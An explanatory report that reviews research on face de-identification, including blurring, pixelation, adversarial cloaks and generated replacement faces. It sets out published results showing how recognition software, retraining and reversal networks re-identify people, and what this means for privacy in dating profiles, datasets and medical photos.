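An attack that uses a neural network can fail just because the tester trained the network badly. MinusFace lets a server recognize a customer without receiving a visible picture of their face, and its developers had reported that a neural network could not rebuild the faces. When Guo and colleagues repeated that attack with the original training settings, Face++, a commercial recognition service, accepted none of the rebuilt faces as the right person. With better settings, it accepted 99.8% of them.

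### Blurred and pixelated faces

In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) trained neural networks on altered photos of known people and tested them on other altered photos of the same people. For blurring, they used YouTube's tool for hiding faces in videos.

| Alteration | People | Random guess | Correct, unaltered photos | Correct, altered photos |
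|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube blur | 40 | 2.5% | 95% | 57.75% |
| Pixelation, squares 16 pixels wide | 40 | 2.5% | 95% | 96.25% |
| Pixelation, squares 16 pixels wide | 530 celebrities | 0.19% | 75.49% | 57.56% |

The pixelated portraits of the 40 people each had about 42 squares, yet the network recognized them as well as the originals. Its accuracy on the two sets, 95% and 96.25%, differed by one photo out of 80. McPherson and colleagues could not identify any of the blurred faces by eye, but the network's top five guesses included the right name 85.75% of the time.

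These networks had an easier task than the stranger does. They chose from a short list that always included the right person, and they had trained on other photos of that person. For the 40 people, they trained on eight of each person's ten portraits, while the stranger has at most one office portrait of Daniel. But the networks were simple even for 2016, and McPherson and colleagues expected better ones to recognize more people.

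The width of the squares matters less than how many cover the face. McPherson and colleagues point to a newspaper photo of a police raid in which the officers' faces appear to be covered by squares 12 pixels wide, and note that the squares in their test hid more. That comparison holds only for faces of similar size. A celebrity's face in their test filled 224 by 224 pixels, which left 196 squares. If an officer's face in the newspaper photo was 60 pixels wide, 12-pixel squares would leave about 25.

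### Recognizing people whose faces are hidden

A solid box over the face still leaves the body, clothes and background visible. *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh et al., 2016) measured how much these reveal. The test used photos of about 600 people from albums on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The software had an average of ten photos of each person, labeled with their identity, and had to identify the same people in other photos.

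| | Labeled photos from the same event | Labeled photos from other events |
|---|---|---|
| Faces visible | 86.4% | 51.1% |
| Black box over every head | 71.3% | 23.9% |
| Always naming the most common person | About 0.8% | About 2% |

Clothing explains much of the difference between the columns. If the friend who took harborfox's beach photo also posted a picture from the same afternoon that named Daniel, the stranger could match the swimming shorts in the two photos. The office portrait shows him in different clothes and a different place, so a black box over his face in the beach photo would make it much harder to match to the portrait.

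Hiding a face in one photo is less effective if other photos in the same album show it. In a preliminary test with labeled photos from other events, the software identified about 15% of people from a photo with a black box over the head. When it could also use their uncovered faces in other unlabeled photos, it identified 39%. It first matched two photos in an album that probably showed the same person, then recognized the visible face. Someone who covers their face in one of four dating profile photos could be exposed in the same way.

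Blurring the head gave less protection than covering it with a black box. Training the software on blurred heads raised its accuracy on photos from other events from 23.5% to 28.8%. Training it on heads covered by black boxes made almost no difference, because the boxes hid all the detail it could have learned from.

All these figures come from tests that chose among about 600 known people. In a gallery of a million, thousands of men have a similar build and own similar shorts, so body and clothing would rarely identify one of them but would be more useful for choosing between a few candidates.

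### Cloaks against retrained software

The cloak on a photo stays the same when a search service changes its model. Todt and colleagues raise this objection, citing *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, a 2021 paper by Radiya-Dixit, Hong, Carlini and Tramèr. The service can run every later model on the same photo, and the cloak fails if even one of them correctly identifies the person.

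Guo and colleagues trained an existing model instead of waiting for a new one. They tested four methods designed to hide people from software while keeping them recognizable to friends. TIP-IM and Protego make small changes to pixels. PerceptFace, the method from *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, generates a new version of the face, and WDP uses a diffusion model. The figures below are rank-1 match rates for the same 192 people. A random guess would be right less than 0.001% of the time.

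| Method | One photo altered, ordinary software | One photo altered, retrained software | Both photos altered, ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1% | 89.6% | 25.5% |
| Protego | 2.6% | 88.0% | 2.6% |
| PerceptFace | 3.6% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| WDP | 0.5% | 48.4% | 68.2% |

The training used 2,048 photos of 1,024 other people. An attacker can produce such photos by running a public cloaking program on public pictures. The retrained software could still recognize ordinary faces, so a search service could use it for its whole index without knowing who had used a cloak.

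Guo and colleagues argue that this weakness is hard to avoid, because if Daniel's friends can recognize him in the altered photo, it still contains information about who he is, and software can learn to use that information. It doesn't follow that every such method must fail completely. WDP held up better than the others, but the retrained software still found almost half of the people WDP was meant to protect.

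Altering both photos can make matching easier, as the last column shows. With PerceptFace, ordinary software matched 91.7% of people when both photos were altered, because the method changed each person's face in a consistent way. The altered photos also differed from the ordinary ones that made up most of the gallery, so few other photos were similar enough to be mistaken for the right match. If Daniel used PerceptFace on both his dating photo and his office portrait, he would probably be easier to find than if he altered only one.

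The test photos came from MS1M, a large collection of celebrity pictures. The original model may have been trained on some of the same people, which Dai and colleagues showed can inflate accuracy. Such overlap would affect the exact percentages more than the difference between the columns, since the retrained software started from the same model.

### Reversing the alteration

Todt and colleagues trained a neural network to turn altered photos back into ordinary ones, then ran standard recognition software on the results. They trained the network on before-and-after pairs of photos of 4,500 people. The test used 300 others, so a random guess would be right 0.33% of the time.

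Researchers tested 15 de-identification methods and at least partly reversed 11 of them. Face recognition software identified the right person in 49.2% of the restored photos, averaged over all 15 methods and three recognition models.

Methods that only rearranged a photo protected identity least. One cut the picture into blocks and shuffled them in a fixed order, but the network learned to put them back, and recognition was almost as accurate as with the original photos. Blurring and pixelation discard some detail, which the network replaced with plausible estimates based on how faces usually look. A bar over the eyes also failed, because the rest of the face still identified the person.

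A formal privacy guarantee did not always protect a photo. One method turned half of the pixels gray and satisfied a version of differential privacy, yet the network reversed it almost perfectly. The guarantee limited what anyone could learn about a single pixel but not about the person, because neighboring pixels in a photo usually have similar colors.

The network did poorly against the four methods that overwrite the whole face: two versions of k-Same and two face generators, DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN. Accuracy after restoration never exceeded 15% for these methods, far below the results for the others, though 15% would still be about 45 times the rate for random guessing.

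The 15% figure is not an upper limit for other attacks. A badly restored face can mislead recognition software more than an altered one, and against DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN and one version of k-Same, the software did better when the testers skipped the restoration and gave it a gallery of altered photos instead.

The 1/*k* limit, which would be 10% for the groups of ten in this test, assumes that the software cannot rule out anyone in a group. Todt and colleagues had to change the k-Same method because they had many photos of each person. They averaged each photo with those of nine people who were not in the gallery, so only one of the ten people in each average was a possible answer. The k-Same result therefore does not contradict the limit.

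The attack worked best when the training photos had the same alteration as the test photos. Its accuracy fell as the difference in blur strength between the training and test photos grew, and it did much worse when the network had trained on another type of alteration. However, the attacker did not need photos of similar people. For most methods, a network trained on computer-generated faces also worked on real ones.

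The study also compared software with 98 volunteers, who judged whether an altered photo and an ordinary one showed the same person. The software, using restored photos, generally did a little better. DeepPrivacy was one of two exceptions, and both people and software scored poorly on it.

### Tests of generated faces

Recent papers on generated faces often report very low match rates, but many of them use naive tests. Salar and colleagues used FaceNet to compare each altered face with the photo it came from, for 1,000 people in each of their datasets. Using the same photo makes the test harder to pass in one respect, because there are no differences in pose or lighting to hinder a match. But FaceNet was a decade old and had not been trained on altered faces, which made the test easier to pass.

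The choice of recognition model used for testing can also favor a method. If a generator uses one model to steer each new face away from the original, a test with that same model will show little resemblance. *Reverse Personalization* (2025) avoids this by using one model to create the faces and two others to test them. In its tests, the NullFace method had the lowest re-identification rate but preserved attributes less well than the paper's proposed method. Two other methods, FAMS and LDFA, often left people recognizable even though they also generate new faces.

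*Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (Rosberg, Englund and colleagues, 2026) tested FIVA, a face replacement system, with six recognition models. At thresholds meant to give a false match rate of one in 1,000, the models matched 0.17% of the new faces to the original person, close to the 0.1% expected by chance.

The researchers then tampered with the photos before FIVA processed them. FIVA uses a recognition model to identify the face it has to hide, so if that model misidentifies the face, the replacement may resemble the real person.

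| Attacker's access | Matched at FMR of 1 in 1,000 | Matched at FMR of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Tampering, using the best substitute model | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Tampering, using the same recognition model as FIVA | 20.1% | 7.3% |

Smoothing the photo before processing it weakened some of these attacks, and training FIVA's recognition model on distorted photos helped against others. The stranger could hardly use these attacks on harborfox, because they would have to tamper with the beach photo before Daniel de-identified it. They are a more realistic concern for a company that de-identifies photos from many sources.

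The 0.17% comes from models that had not been trained on FIVA's output. Rosberg and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an attacker who collects enough output from some systems of this kind can learn to reverse them. A replacement face may therefore be less safe if thousands of people use the same program and anyone can study its results.

Alam and colleagues tested their own key-based method, FaceAnonyMixer, against an attacker trained on pairs of original and altered photos. They report that it protected between 93.8% and 99.3% of faces at an FMR of one in 1,000. The reported protection fell to between 74% and 95% at one in 100,000, which is puzzling, because a stricter threshold should produce fewer matches and so protect more faces. An independent test would be more convincing.

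These methods are hard to rank because papers test them with different photos, models and thresholds. Wei and colleagues call for standard benchmarks that measure privacy, utility and image quality together. These benchmarks would be most useful if they included an attacker who could train on each method's output.

### How useful the altered photos remain

Todt and colleagues asked 450 regular social media users to rate how natural portraits looked on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person saw ten portraits with different alterations, or none. Fawkes, which is designed to make nearly invisible changes, produced some of the most natural-looking photos, but the network could largely reverse its changes. DeepPrivacy's faces were hard to reverse and also scored above the average of 0.57 for naturalness, so a more private method does not always produce a less natural picture.

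The participants were not eager to use any of the methods on social media. Their average agreement with doing so never exceeded 0.45, although over 60% said they worried about automatic face recognition there. They rated closely cropped photos of other people's faces and might have felt differently about their own photos.

To check expression and pose, researchers usually use software to measure the photo before and after the change. *Beyond Inference Intervention* compares the positions of facial features, head angle, expression and gaze direction. Todt and colleagues used software that estimates age, sex, race and emotion, and found fairly high similarity for most methods. They scaled the scores between the best and worst results in their own test, so readers cannot tell from a high score what share of smiles were preserved or how many years the apparent age changed.

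These measurements are also little help in judging whether a de-identified photo is still medically useful. A replacement face can keep the head angle and gaze direction but lose a rash that a dermatologist needs to see. It could also add a blemish that the patient never had. A hospital would have to check the signs it wanted to preserve, preferably by asking doctors to examine the original and altered photos.

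Blurring the faces in training photos seems to do little harm to general image software. The curators of DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web, trained models on images with and without blurred faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models performed similarly on the curators' benchmarks. Most of those tasks presumably don't depend on faces, so the result would not carry over to a program that recognizes facial expressions.

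The models trained on blurred faces still classified people's race and gender much better than chance. The curators suggested the models might have learned from other parts of the pictures or from faces the blurring had missed.

Alam and colleagues also measured how well a website could recognize returning users by FaceAnonyMixer's artificial faces. They used the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. On one set of photos, it was lower with the artificial faces (1.9%) than with the originals (2.7%).

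### Faces that the software missed

A de-identification method can protect only the faces that its software detects. CommonPool uses a free face detector called SCRFD to mark faces, and its download program blurs the marked areas by default. Before releasing the collection, the curators measured that SCRFD found 90.53% of faces, compared with 93.75% for Amazon's commercial service.

Hong and colleagues checked the results by running Amazon's detector on 100,000 randomly selected images. In 1,445 of them, it reported at least one face where SCRFD had found none. The researchers then inspected all 1,445 manually.

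| What the image showed | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A human face | 854 | 59.1% |
| A drawing or cartoon | 357 | 24.7% |
| No face | 234 | 16.2% |

The 854 images are 0.85% of the sample. The same rate across the whole collection would give about 109 million images, with a 95% confidence interval from 100 million to 119 million. The true number is probably higher, because Amazon's detector also misses faces and the count excludes images in which SCRFD found only some of the faces.

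Most of the missed faces were small, covering less than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20). Face matching software would have difficulty matching many of them. But the researchers also found many clear faces, including profile pictures in screenshots that showed the person's full name. Of the 854 images, 52 came with a name, 155 with a location, and 48 showed a child.

In another part of the audit, Hong and colleagues found 139 images that showed a human face and had a caption or text in the image giving someone's full name along with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The detector had marked no faces in 20 of these images (14%), so they were left unblurred.

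The blurring is also easy to avoid. CommonPool consists of links, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. Anyone can switch the blurring off, and the file that marks where the faces are would help someone extract them.

### Whether altering photos helps once named photos are public

Acquisti and colleagues concluded in 2014 that blurring faces in databases and *k*-anonymizing photos are "ineffectual" when public data already allow re-identification. They did not test either method, but based this conclusion on how many named photos people had already put online.

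The argument is convincing for the gallery. If the networking site blurred Daniel's portrait, the stranger could still look for him on his employer's website or in a friend's album. The argument also applies to the campus experiment, because the researchers took the probe photos themselves with a webcam, and nothing the volunteers did to their unnamed photos online would have changed those.

The argument is much weaker when the unnamed photo is the only probe. A match needs two usable pictures, so removing the face from the unnamed photo can prevent a match however many named portraits exist. If the dating site in the first experiment had replaced every member's face before publishing the profiles, PittPatt would have had little to compare with the Facebook photos. Acquisti and colleagues list photo quality among the limits on face recognition.

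De-identification can help when someone controls a sensitive picture before it becomes public and does not need to show what the person looks like. Research data are the clearest case. Participants in a brain imaging study may have hundreds of named photos online that the researchers can't remove, but the researchers can alter the scans before sharing them. In the tests described earlier, replacing the face prevented most matches. The same reasoning applies to a newspaper that hides a witness's face.

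Protection depends on altering every copy of a photo, including any original that a reverse image search could find. Suppose a replacement method lowers the hit rate in the stranger's search from 95% to 5%. With coverage still at 30%, the chance of a correct link falls from 28.5% to 1.5%. But suppose harborfox has three photos and the dating site's software misses 9.5% of faces, as SCRFD did. If the misses are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one photo still shows his real face, and the overall chance of a correct link rises to about 8.5%. The software would probably miss fewer faces in profile photos, which tend to be large and clear, but a person should still check the results.

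Acquisti and colleagues are closer to being right about dating profiles, although for a different reason. A replacement face would mislead the men Daniel wants to meet, and retrained software may recognize him despite a cloak. He could leave his face off the profile and send a photo privately to people he trusts, but each of them could then use it to search for matching images.
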